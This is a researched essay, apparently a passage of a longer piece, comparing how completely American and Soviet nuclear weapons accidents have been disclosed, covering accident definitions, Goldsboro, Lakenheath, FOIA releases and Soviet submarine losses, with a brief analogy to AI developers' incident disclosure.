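# American and Soviet nuclear accident records: unequal disclosure and the comparison of secretive AI programs

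## The two accident records and why their counts could differ

A nuclear weapon can burn, break open, fall from an aircraft or sink with a submarine without producing a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and both had accidents with them. The public knows far more about the American accidents. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), the Pentagon compiled a list of 32 serious accidents since 1950 because a Titan II missile had blown up in its silo in Arkansas in September 1980. Neither the Soviet nor the Russian government has published anything comparable. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the Soviet record "fragmentary and incomplete". Almost no documents are available, so historians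 depend on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews.

Secrecy may well explain why more American than Soviet accidents are on record, as many people believe, but the two lists alone cannot settle the question. The online chronology *Broken Arrow Nuclear Weapon Accidents* attributes its mostly American entries to Russia admitting only the failures it can no longer hide. The United States may also have had more accidents, for instance because it moved its weapons around more. The same difficulty now arises with AI developers, who also differ widely in how much they disclose about their incidents.

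### What counts as an accident

Any count depends on a definition. Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the one that the Pentagon's researchers used. An accident, in their sense, is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that has at least one of these results:

- an accidental or unauthorized launch that could create a risk of war
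- a nuclear detonation
- a fire in the weapon, or an explosion of its conventional explosives
- radioactive contamination
- the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon, including a deliberate drop from an aircraft in trouble
- a hazard to the public, "actual or implied"

Using this test, the researchers excluded two events from a 1968 Pentagon list. In 1963, a small rocket on a Titan missile at Moses Lake, Washington, fired unintentionally but damaged neither the missile nor its warhead. In 1966, a warhead aboard a Navy frigate in Florida came off its missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. The researchers classed the fall as a "significant incident", one step below an accident.

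The American services have code words for these steps. In the Navy's 1978 definitions, a Broken Arrow is an accident of the kind just described that carries no risk of starting a war. An event that does carry that risk is a Nucflash. A Bent Spear is a significant incident that falls short of an accident, and a Dull Sword is any lesser incident with a nuclear weapon. The current Air Force manual, *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), lists damage that forces the Department of Energy to re-certify a weapon as a Bent Spear. Its Dull Swords include a possible lightning strike on a weapon and a brake problem on a vehicle certified to tow one. A country that published its Dull Swords would look far more dangerous than one that published only its Broken Arrows, even if their safety records were identical.

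The vocabulary also varies over time and between offices. In 1978 the Navy classed a stolen or lost weapon as a Broken Arrow, while the Air Force now classes it as an Empty Quiver. The Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010) uses "incident" broadly, to include both accidents and hostile acts. In the code-word scheme, an accident is an event at the level of a Broken Arrow and an incident is anything less serious, which is a more useful distinction for counting.

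The labels rank events mostly by their outcome, which is a poor guide to how close they came to something worse. In November 1950 the crew of an American bomber in difficulty dropped a bomb over the St. Lawrence River in Quebec. The bomb lacked its capsule, the removable core of nuclear material, so a nuclear explosion was impossible, yet the event is on the list of 32. In August 2007 a B-52 flew nearly 1,500 miles with nuclear-armed missiles that its crew took for conventional ones. The Pentagon called this a Bent Spear, a term for serious events without a threat of detonation (Baker, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, 2007). The six missiles then sat unnoticed at a base in Louisiana for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008). The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in The American Scholar's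 *On the Brink* that in an emergency the pilots would not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons, because they did not know they were carrying any.

A further source of confusion is that popular lists throw together four kinds of event:

- *Weapon accidents* endanger or damage a nuclear weapon or its components.
- *Naval reactor accidents* affect the power plant of a ship or submarine, whether or not it has weapons on board. The Navy's word for them in 1978 was Faded Giant.
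- *Accidents in weapons production* happen where workers make, assemble or dismantle weapons and their materials.
- *False warnings of attack* need not damage anything. A computer, radar or satellite signals missiles that do not exist, as a Soviet satellite system did in September 1983, and the danger lies in how people respond.

Podvig separates false warnings from weapon accidents because they carry different risks. A false warning could plausibly start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. An accidental detonation would be a disaster, but in most cases it would probably not lead to nuclear war.

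The chronology *Broken Arrows* shows what goes wrong without such distinctions. It opens with the figure of 32 weapon accidents and then includes the reactor failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 in 1961, the reactor troubles of the Soviet icebreaker *Lenin*, and a collision between an American and a Soviet submarine in 1969. The two reactor cases add to the Soviet list a kind of event that the Pentagon's definition excludes from the American one. Some cases are borderline. In 1963 about 123,000 pounds of high explosive from obsolete weapons blew up at a government storage site in Texas where workers were taking the weapons apart. That could count as a weapon accident or a production accident, as long as the same rule applies to both countries.

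### Three explanations for the gap

Suppose that someone has applied one definition to both countries. One list of recorded accidents, meaning those that the public knows of, can still be longer than the other for three reasons. The country may have had more *exposure*: more armed flights, more weapon movements or more reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). It may have had a higher *accident rate*, which is the number of accidents that happened per unit of exposure. Or it may have had a higher *disclosure probability*, the chance that an accident which happened becomes publicly known. The three multiply:

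**expected recorded accidents = exposure × accident rate × disclosure probability**

The numbers in the following cases are invented. Each case pairs an open program with one that differs from it in a single respect, such as being secretive. In every case, the public ends up with the same two lists, one of nine accidents and one of three.

| Case | Program | Exposure (weapon movements) | Accidents per 1,000 movements | Accidents that happened | Disclosure probability | Expected recorded accidents |
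|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer program discloses more | A | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| | B | 10,000 | 3 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Only exposure differs | A | 30,000 | 1 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| | B | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Only the accident rate differs | A | 10,000 | 3 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| | B | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

In the top case, program A is three times as safe as program B but has a public list three times as long, so a reader who ranked the programs by their lists would get the order backwards. In the bottom case, the same reader would be right, but could not tell from the totals which case applied.

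When the expected number of accidents is this small, the actual count can differ from it considerably by chance. If accidents occur independently of one another, a program with an expected count of three will have none about one time in twenty, and six or more about one time in twelve. A short list of accidents is therefore weak evidence about a program's underlying risk, even without comparing it to another program.

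Because the factors multiply, the explanations do not exclude each other. Suppose one country has twelve times as many recorded accidents as another and carried out four times as much risky activity. Exposure then accounts for a factor of four, and differences in accident rate and disclosure together account for the remaining factor of three. The country with the longer list could even have the lower accident rate, if it disclosed a sufficiently larger share of its accidents. Proving that the United States flew more armed bombers would therefore leave less of the gap for secrecy to explain, but it would not refute the claim that the Soviet Union hid accidents.

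What can separate the explanations is a look inside the totals, at particular kinds of accident.

If disclosure alone explains the gap, the gap should shrink for accidents that are too visible to hide, such as the loss of a submarine with its crew or contamination that drifts across a border. For those, the disclosure probability approaches one in any country. American practice suggests that disclosure does depend on visibility. Under the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023), officials refuse to confirm or deny that weapons are at a given place, even when the answer is widely known. But the commander at the scene must confirm their presence if the public may be in danger, and may do so to prevent widespread alarm. The list of 32 is consistent with a similar policy. The Pentagon withheld the locations of the overseas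 accidents for diplomatic reasons, except for Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), the only two accidents that spread nuclear material widely. The test is limited, though, because outsiders may see an accident, such as a ship fire, without learning whether nuclear weapons were involved.

If exposure explains the gap, the extra American accidents should come from activities that only the United States carried out. The obvious candidate is airborne alert, the American practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air in peacetime, for which Podvig finds no Soviet counterpart. Under this explanation, the American record without accidents from such activities should look much like the Soviet one.

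If a difference in accident rates explains the gap between the counts, the gap should remain under both of these tests. One country should still have more accidents for the same amount of the same activity, including more of the accidents that neither country could have concealed.

In real cases, the three factors are harder to separate because they influence one another. Airborne alert took American bombers over and near the territory of allies, and Spanish and Danish representatives monitored the cleanups at Palomares and Thule. Only the United States flew these missions, and their accidents were hard to hide, so a higher American count for this activity fits the exposure and disclosure explanations equally well. Activities that both countries' navies and missile forces carried out allow a clearer comparison.

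Accidents can also change exposure. The Pentagon named the Palomares and Thule accidents among its reasons for ending airborne alert in 1968, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack. Secrecy may also raise the accident rate. Podvig argues that secrecy and barriers between parts of a nuclear complex limit what an organization can learn from its mishaps. If so, a program that is unlikely to disclose its accidents may have more of them because of that secrecy, although outsiders cannot tell whether the Soviet services learned from theirs in private.

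### Sagan's book and the missing Soviet counterpart

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified American archives to find out whether nuclear weapons really had such a good safety record, and if so, why. He concluded that backup systems, disciplined personnel and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe, although some scholars of organizations held that these can make even very dangerous technology reliable. He found cases of nuclear-armed bombers that got lost and flew into the Soviet warning net, of Air Force officers who tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and of false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis that led some pilots and radar operators to believe an attack had begun.

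More importantly for the counts, Sagan found that some B-52 crashes with thermonuclear weapons aboard had disappeared from the official histories. The probability that an American accident was disclosed was therefore well below one for a long time, and the American record is long partly because outsiders later investigated.

American law helps researchers obtain secret records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request government records and sue an agency that refuses. Through mandatory declassification review, a requester can make an agency reconsider whether a named document must stay secret. The Soviet Union had no equivalent procedures. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has used FOIA requests and lawsuits for decades to obtain nuclear documents, and the record is still growing. In November 2022, the National Security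 Archive (2022) published a newly released history of American efforts to prevent accidental detonations, which William Stevens, a former official of the Sandia weapons laboratory, had written in 2001. Any count of recorded accidents therefore reflects what had been disclosed by a certain date, and researchers have had more legal help in adding to the American record.

Sagan's book covers only American operations. Podvig has said it would be valuable to compare the American record with the Soviet and Russian one, and has collected what is available on Soviet and Russian accidents. He thinks the most serious Soviet accidents are probably known, but some lesser ones may never have become public.

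## American accident lists, released documents and whistleblowers

In September 1980 an airman servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet and caused a leak, and fuel filled the silo until the missile exploded. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead into a ditch 200 yards away, but it did not detonate, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Air Force could not have hidden an explosion that large, but some of the other accidents on the list of 32 that the Pentagon then compiled had been unknown to the public, as Unredacted pointed out.

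### The list and its gaps

The official count of accidents was thirteen in the late 1960s. The Air Force released summaries of 26 accidents in 1977, and officials wrote one more summary after the Damascus accident. In December 1980 and January 1981, researchers from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy went through the available records and added another five. The resulting Department of Defense report, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, is still the official list.

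The researchers marked the accidents that the Pentagon had already included in a 1968 chronology, so readers can see which kinds became public early. The list has eleven Air Force accidents from January 1958 to March 1961. Nine happened in the United States or just off its coast, and all nine were in the 1968 chronology. The other two happened at bases abroad, and the Air Force released its summaries of them only in 1977. The sample is small, but it suggests that the government first disclosed the accidents that local people had already seen.

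The researchers believed that their list was complete, though they thought it "possible but not likely" that an early accident was missing, because the services had followed different reporting rules, particularly in the early years. They restricted the list to operational weapons, which may be why it has no entry for Johnston Island in the Pacific, where missiles with nuclear warheads failed during weapons tests in 1962. In 1983 the Defense Nuclear Agency declassified background on these accidents and issued a press release, which the news media ignored.

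The journalist Eric Schlosser reconstructed the Damascus accident in his book *Command and Control* (2013). In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), he says that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear detonation, because the bomb was incomplete or contained no nuclear material. In one case, a B-47 that disappeared over the Mediterranean in 1956 was carrying no bomb, only two capsules of nuclear material in carrying cases. Schlosser gives the Pentagon some credit for listing such events, but he is troubled that the list omits others that could have led to a detonation.

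### The incident file of 1957–1967

Schlosser's evidence is *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a formerly secret compilation by the Defense Atomic Support Agency that he obtained under FOIA. The agency, part of the Pentagon, collected reports of mishaps from the services and their contractors and circulated summaries to commanders, usually every quarter. The compilation covers July 1957 to March 1967. NTI gives its length as 245 pages, but the printed page numbers end in the low 220s, so Drollette's figure of 225 must be right.

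Schlosser counts about 1,000 accidents and incidents in the file. The agency's own figures for one year are consistent with that total. It recorded 6 accidents and 108 incidents from September 1960 through August 1961, a rate that would produce more than 1,100 events in a decade. But the rate varied considerably. The agency recorded only 42 events in the fifteen months from January 1966 through March 1967, perhaps because crews had become more careful or because units had stopped reporting minor events.

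Most of the events were minor. The agency did not describe 64 of the 108 incidents in that busy year because of "their minor nature and lack of significance". The incidents it did describe over the decade include a bubble in the seal of a warhead and a van carrying six warhead components that overturned because the driver had dozed off. Some of Schlosser's examples are milder in the file than in his retelling. He mentions a Genie missile that a crew released from a fighter by mistake and that fell onto a trailer. According to the file, it had minor scratches and a slightly damaged heater blanket. He also mentions a Jupiter warhead that came off its missile when explosive bolts fired. According to the file, it fell about ten feet, and a later examination found no damage.

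Some of the agency's other entries are alarming. In the autumn of 1961, some days after a severe electrical storm, technicians found tritium leaking inside the warhead of a Jupiter missile. Tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion, had passed from its reservoir into the core, which normally happens only during the firing sequence. In January 1967, a warning lamp lit up on a B-52 that a crew was preparing for flight. The switches on three of its four hydrogen bombs were at "ready" instead of "safe". Tests of the bomb rack found no fault.

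At least one event seems to belong on the Pentagon's list by the Pentagon's own definition, which covers the burning of a nuclear weapon. Before December 1959, a faulty heater set fire to a storage building, and the explosives in an atomic demolition munition burned. The munition was a war reserve weapon, not a training model. No entry on the list matches this fire. The list's compilers wrote that the Army, the main user of such munitions, had never had an event serious enough to include.

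According to Nextgov's *Q&A* with Schlosser, a separate 1970 report, ordered by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. People sometimes mistake this figure for a count of accidents. One bomber crash can involve four weapons and one train derailment many more, so the number of events must have been lower. The figure therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Schlosser's count of about 1,000 events, which covers a shorter period and includes trivial ones.

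No Soviet counterpart to the incident file is public, so these larger American numbers can't be compared with Soviet ones. A comparison of the two countries has to be limited to serious accidents, and even that depends heavily on the rules for what goes on a list, as the case of Lakenheath shows.

### The fire at Lakenheath

In January 1961, a pilot started the engine of an F-100D fighter at Lakenheath, an American air base in Suffolk, England. The plane was on alert with a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb mounted underneath. The plane's fuel tanks dropped onto the runway and ruptured, the fuel ignited, and flames engulfed the bomb. Firefighters put them out before the bomb's conventional explosives could go off. The fire is not on the list of 32, and Schlosser, who uncovered it through a FOIA request, told Drollette that the American and British governments both denied it had happened.

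An entry in the incident file matches the Lakenheath fire in aircraft, bomb, cause and date, but does not name the base. The Defense Atomic Support Agency classed the event as an incident, not an accident, and its account is less alarming than Schlosser's. The fire heated the bomb for about two minutes. Technicians found no radiation, saw that the switches were at "safe" and concluded that the heat was not enough to set off any arming components. They still removed the high-voltage battery and moved the bomb away from other weapons. Afterwards the agency wanted fire trucks to wait closer to the aircraft.

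Schlosser attributes the omission to geography, since accidents abroad are easier to hide. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Department of Defense did list a nearly identical fire at an unnamed Pacific base in January 1959. There too, an F-100 shed its fuel tanks at engine start and the fuel burned. The two fires differed in the damage to the bomb. In what appears to be the agency's entry on the Pacific fire, parts of the bomb's casing melted and some detonators showed fire damage, and the agency classed the event as an accident. It recorded no such damage at Lakenheath. The 1981 compilers could therefore have left Lakenheath out by following their definition, which covers a weapon that burns but not one that only gets hot, though they could also have included it as a "public hazard, actual or implied".

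The fire that the list omits carried the greater risk of a nuclear explosion. In the Pacific fire, the capsule of nuclear material was nowhere near the aircraft, so a nuclear detonation was impossible. The Mark 28 in the other fire was a sealed-pit weapon, with its nuclear material built in. According to a laboratory history in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia's engineers identified the Mark 28 in the mid-1970s as one of four weapon types whose risk of accidental detonation needed urgent attention. The list is therefore a poor record of near-disasters. Honest officials could still have produced it, but the denials are harder to excuse.

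### How close Goldsboro came

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell on farmland. Nobody could deny the crash, and it is on the list. The summary there is roughly that one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, the other broke apart on impact, and neither exploded. It omits how far the first bomb had gone through the steps that lead to a detonation.

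The secret incident file already contained the sequence. As the aircraft broke up, the bombs shifted inside it and pulled out their safing pins. When they fell clear, their arming rods came out, just as in a deliberate attack. The bomb with the parachute then behaved much as its designers had intended it to behave over a target:

1. Its low-voltage batteries came on and a timer started.
2. When the timer ran out, the high-voltage batteries came on.
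3. These should then have charged the X-unit, the device that stores the electricity for firing the detonators. A switch in the "safe" position prevented this.
4. The bomb hit the ground, and the impact produced a firing signal. With the X-unit uncharged, nothing happened.

A version of this story became public in 1962, when the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in *Kill and Overkill* that five of the six safety mechanisms on a 24-megaton bomb had failed. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety work at Sandia, wrote a secret memo to correct Lapp's account. Jones counted three failures out of four mechanisms, but he agreed that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe, and he judged this type of bomb not safe enough for airborne alert. The memo became public only in September 2013, when The Guardian published it after Schlosser had obtained it under FOIA. Lapp was also wrong about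 the yield, which was about 4 megatons for each bomb, but he was right about the switch. That is some reason not to dismiss unofficial accounts of Soviet accidents merely because a detail is false.

In 2014, the National Security Archive published Sandia's February 1961 analysis of the condition of both bombs, with parts blacked out. The bomb without a parachute had never been close to detonating, because its timer had not run to the end. The impact had turned the indicator on its safety switch to "armed", but it had also wrecked the switch's contacts, which the bomb needed to detonate. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense at the time of the crash, said a few years later that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. In 2021, the government released a much fuller version of the analysis, along with a second Sandia report on the crash that had not been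 public before.

At Goldsboro, the switch prevented an accidental detonation, as intended. But the bomb was supposed to have several independent protections, and the breakup of the aircraft had removed most of them at once because it resembled a deliberate drop. The switch that remained was not reliable either. According to Schlosser, identical ones later turned out to be defective. The incident file describes a similar problem with another type of bomb. In the autumn of 1961, after a B-47 had spent two weeks on ground alert, tests on its hydrogen bombs showed an arming switch in the armed position, and the aircraft's wiring carried enough voltage to have moved it. The outcome at Goldsboro was lucky insofar as nothing of this kind had happened to that bomb's switch.

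The Goldsboro accident shows that disclosure comes in degrees, which matters for the comparison with the Soviet record. A count of recorded accidents would have included it in 1961 and would include it now. But it was first known as a plane crash with bombs on board, and later as perhaps the nearest the United States has come to destroying part of its own territory. A Soviet accident known only in outline could be equally misleading.

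### Safety engineers and leakers

Robert Peurifoy and William Stevens were the leading safety engineers at Sandia during the Cold War. Neither had seen the incident file until Schlosser showed it to them, and many of the events in it were new to them. Schlosser told Drollette that this upset them greatly. The military had thought hundreds of the events too minor to report to Sandia. Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist, had run into a similar problem in 1959, when he had to get accident data from reluctant services for a study of weapons safety. He recommended a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was then in charge of the weapons laboratories. Secrecy thus kept information not only from the public but also from people inside the program who had clearances and needed it for their work.

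After retiring, both men helped explain what the documents left out. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, drew on three decades of work on preventing accidents. ("S2C" stands for safety, security and use control.) According to the National Security Archive, he wrote candidly and named the officials who in his view had dodged their responsibilities. In one episode, in 1974, a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the government in a letter that seven weapons systems carried by aircraft needed repair or retirement. Sandia's staff supported the warning with a board displaying weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Defense officials were furious, and the response was mostly delay.

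Progress on one weapon came after the dispute reached Congress and the press. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, and Peurifoy told him about the arsenal's problems. Sandia's directors later testified before Congress, and The Washington Post exposed safety concerns about the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. By the end of 1990, Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney had permanently banned crews from loading that missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. Schlosser told Nextgov that progress should not have depended on a senator's chance visit, and that Sandia's engineers could arguably have gone to the newspapers themselves.

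Retired insiders are not neutral witnesses. Peurifoy and Stevens had spent years arguing for better safety devices against officials who thought the existing ones good enough, so showing that the old weapons were dangerous also vindicates them. The National Security Archive values Stevens's history highly but notes that a complete one would need more from the military commands and the secretary of defense's office. The available documents largely support the engineers. The reports on Goldsboro were written within weeks of the crash, long before any dispute over the weapons of the 1970s.

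Serving officers have also made events public, including the mistaken B-52 flight of August 2007 from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The plane carried six missiles that were being retired, and their warheads should have been removed before the flight. According to NTI, the Air Force took a day and a half to notice that the warheads were missing. The public learned of the flight about a week after it happened, when officers told the newspaper Military Times without permission. An investigation and a shake-up of the Air Force's leadership followed. The flight was classed as a Bent Spear, a category excluded from the list of 32, so it might have remained an internal matter without the leak.

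### How researchers get documents released

Leaks are unpredictable, and most of the detail about older accidents comes from formal requests, such as those made under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In *Nuclear Weapon Accidents and Incidents Since 2010*, Pfeiffer (2019), then a doctoral student, asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons, for records of any incident or accident since 2010, from Dull Swords up to Broken Arrows. He offered to pay up to $30 in fees. The law gives an agency twenty working days to respond. The agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts of a record and cite a legal exemption for what it withholds. A requester normally has to appeal a refusal within the agency before suing.

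Nearly every deletion in the incident file has a label citing FOIA's third exemption and the Atomic Energy Act. The exemption covers information that another law keeps secret, and the Act keeps the design of nuclear weapons secret. Some deletions are hard to understand. In the entry on Goldsboro, the censors removed what appears to be the model of the two bombs, although the government has also released a Sandia report on the same crash with "MK 39 MOD 2 Bombs" in its title.

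Mandatory declassification review suits a researcher who already knows which document to ask for. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then, for most kinds of secret, to a panel of officials from several agencies, but not normally to a court. The National Security Archive used such reviews to obtain Carlson's 1959 study and a 1987 history of weapons safety by R. N. Brodie of Sandia. Carlson had concluded that weapons that had to be ready for use could not be perfectly safe, so the military would have to "play the percentages". Brodie reported that reviewers in the 1970s could not calculate how unsafe some of the weapons were.

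One release often leads to the next. Stevens's history lists more than 200 reports, many of them still secret, and researchers can now request each one by title. Stevens had meant the history to circulate widely among government specialists, but Sandia distributed it at a higher level of secrecy than he wanted. He wrote a shorter version, but the Department of Energy raised its classification. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and could publish it only eight years later, with much of the section on Goldsboro blacked out. The Archive appealed for the release of the rest.

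Some requests for much shorter documents have gone no faster. *Broken Arrow Incidents*, a page on The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, describes a 2009 request for a summary of Navy nuclear weapon accidents from the 1970s. The government waived the fees, but the dispute over releasing the summary was still going on in March 2015. Later that year the same requester, John Greenewald, asked the National Nuclear Security Administration for three more accident summaries from Sandia's files, dated 1966, 1968 and 1971. Evidently the government compiled several summaries besides the two that people usually cite.

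There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. In 1961 Stevens himself worried that nuclear weapons manuals were thorough enough to help someone set off a weapon without authority, and he wanted fewer people to have them. But Schlosser told Nextgov that many of the deletions he came across protected bureaucracies from embarrassment, since they concerned weapons and an enemy that no longer existed. The deleted bomb model in the Goldsboro entry supports him, though no one can tell how typical it is without seeing the other deletions.

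### What is still hidden

Accidents abroad remain the clearest gap, because officials will not normally confirm where nuclear weapons are, and the list of 32 accidents omits most of the foreign locations. Researchers have identified some of them. On January 31, 1958, a B-47 carrying a nuclear weapon burned for seven hours at a site the Department of Defense identifies only as an "overseas base". The National Security Archive has published a State Department letter from March 1958, written soon after a nuclear mishap at the American base at Sidi Slimane in Morocco, which was almost certainly the same fire. The letter's writer, George Vest, expected more accidents as more nuclear weapons arrived in Western Europe. A historian could match the letter to the fire because the accident was already on the list. The Lakenheath fire was not on the list, and Schlosser found it in other records.

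Some mishaps were never written down. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he watched handlers pull out a Mark 7 atomic bomb's arming wires while unloading it from a plane, which started the arming sequence. A weapons designer told Schlosser that technicians at an air base in Florida had once charged a bomb's X-unit by accident and were terrified that it would go off. These are recollections, and the designer's is second-hand, but the incident file makes them believable. In one entry, a crew lowered a training bomb from an aircraft with its arming wires still attached. The wires came out, and the bomb completed its firing sequence. The Defense Atomic Support Agency added that it had heard of three very similar cases. Such mistakes evidently happened, but the file cannot show how many went unreported.

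Little is public about the years since 1980. Officially, there has been no Broken Arrow since Damascus, which is quite possible. The airborne alert flights that had caused several of the worst accidents ended in 1968, and Schlosser, a critic of official figures, considers today's weapons far safer than the old ones. A serious accident that spread radioactive material outside a base would also be hard to conceal. But for less serious accidents in recent decades, the United States has published no list to compare with the file of 1957–1967. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Pfeiffer a final response, but even a full answer from that agency might not include everything in the separate records of the Air Force and the Navy, whose crews handle the weapons day to day.

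## Soviet and Russian admissions, memoirs and prosecuted insiders

Researchers who study Soviet accidents have no incident file to request and no official list to correct. In a February 2025 working paper, Podvig calls the documentary evidence "virtually nonexistent". The Soviet record is therefore mostly testimony, which depends on what people chose to tell and when they felt safe telling it.

### Podvig's inventory

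According to Podvig, the Soviet Union lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea, with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. He does not name them, but two must be K-219, which sank north of Bermuda in October 1986, and the *Komsomolets*, which burned and sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989. The third is presumably a Golf-class missile submarine that sank in 1968. The figure of 25 probably counts each missile as one weapon, because the National Security Archive (2016) puts about 30 warheads on K-219 alone. K-219's missiles seem to have carried two warheads each, judging by an extract from the book *Hostile Waters* in Bangor Daily News' *Submarines of the Cold War*.

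An accident at Vilyuchinsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula, resembled the one at Damascus. A submarine was taking on an R-29 missile with a nuclear warhead when someone mistakenly damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded. Its warhead landed in the water undamaged, and the Soviets recovered it. Podvig's paper dates the accident to September 1977, citing a 2008 article by V. V. Korotkikh, "On the Brink of Catastrophe". Some accounts give 1976, but without a source, so 1977 is the better date.

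Two UR-100 intercontinental missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, when the Soviet Union was deploying the type very quickly. One explosion was in the Perm region. The other was near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a missile's engines ignited on August 5 and the blast killed 13 people. Podvig's *Early accidents with ICBMs* (2008) drew on an article about the system for monitoring missiles on duty, which the military had created because of these two accidents. The article gave few details, and Podvig at first had to infer the type of missile. His 2025 paper lists both explosions as accidents with nuclear-armed missiles but does not describe what happened to the warheads. It cites an official 2008 account, "Safety Is Guaranteed", for the claim that there were no others.

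In November 1955 a Tu-16 bomber took off to drop a thermonuclear bomb in a test, and bad weather forced the crew to land with the bomb still on board. The landing frightened everyone involved but damaged nothing, so it would not count as an accident under the Pentagon's definition. It may be the only time a Soviet bomber landed with a live nuclear weapon, since Soviet bombers apparently never flew armed patrols.

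Podvig left two other stories out of the paper because he had only heard them and could not find a documented account. In one, sailors at a Northern Fleet base accidentally launched a torpedo or cruise missile while loading it onto a surface ship, and it came down harmlessly on the other side of the bay. In the other, apparently from the 1990s, a missile caught fire while hanging from a crane. The American record contains similar recollections, such as Harold Agnew's story of the arming wires, but researchers can compare those with the incident file.

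By the Pentagon's definition, the inventory contains six accidents: the three submarines, the two silo explosions and Vilyuchinsk. The 2011 fire on the submarine *Yekaterinburg* would be a seventh if the vessel was carrying warheads. Only four of the six happened before the end of 1980, compared with 32 accidents on the American list for that period.

Podvig's inventory omits some accidents that are already public. Tereshkin (2000), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, describes the loss of K-429, an attack submarine that sank in the Pacific in 1983 with nuclear weapons aboard, killing sixteen men. The Navy later raised the submarine, which may be why Podvig does not count it among the three losses, but he does not list it among his other accidents either. He also omits the near-sinking of TK-17, a huge Typhoon-class missile submarine, in the White Sea in 1991, which TWZ's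 *The Harrowing Tale Of The Nuke-Laden Russian Typhoon Class Sub* recounts. Secrecy cannot explain these omissions, and a compiler with broader criteria could lengthen the Soviet list from public sources alone.

### Leitenberg's higher count

Leitenberg (1995) reports in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History* that he had identified 10 major and 41 minor Soviet accidents by 1976, using the same categories as for the United States. Podvig's later inventory lists only three accidents up to that year.

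Leitenberg's paper, a draft partly in outline form, does not list the ten, so nobody can match them with Podvig's three. He may have had evidence that Podvig lacks or did not use. He may also have included accidents to ships or missiles that could have carried nuclear weapons, without proof that they did. He is careful about this distinction for Britain and France, whose nuclear-capable aircraft often crashed, but with no substantiated case of a nuclear weapon on board. But his list of Soviet ships that sank or burned does not state which ones carried nuclear weapons. The ten are therefore a reason to doubt that Podvig's list is complete, but they do not establish a minimum for the true number.

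The ratio of minor to major accidents is more informative. Leitenberg found about four minor Soviet accidents for every major one, while the American incident file for the year from September 1960 has 18 incidents for every accident. Different people applied the two sets of categories, so they will not match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that outsiders missed far more of the minor Soviet events than of the major ones. That fits Podvig's view that the gaps in the record are mostly among the lesser accidents. Leitenberg also quotes the American admiral Watkins, who in 1975 spoke of more than 200 Soviet submarine accidents in ten years. Leitenberg points out that this figure very likely includes minor accidents, and many of the accidents may not have involved weapons.

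### What officials admitted about the Yekaterinburg

The *Yekaterinburg* fire shows how little an official admission can settle. On December 29, 2011, welding set fire to the missile submarine while it was in dock at a shipyard near Murmansk. The fire injured 19 people, took two days to put out and was visible from several kilometers away, so the Navy could not have hidden it for long, but it could hide whether there were nuclear warheads on board.

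The official account changed several times:

- Authorities first said that all nuclear weapons had left the submarine well before the fire, according to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Addresses Fire on Sub*.
- In early February 2012 Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defense industry, admitted that there had been "armaments" on board, in breach of the rules for repairs. TASS's *Rogozin admits weapons were onboard nuclear sub during fire* adds that he did not specify which.
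- Later that month, the magazine *Vlast* quoted Navy sources who said that the submarine had been carrying 16 missiles with four nuclear warheads each.
- In February 2018 Rogozin mentioned in a newspaper interview that workers had failed to remove the "ballistic missiles". The next day the Northern Fleet insisted that these had no warheads on them.

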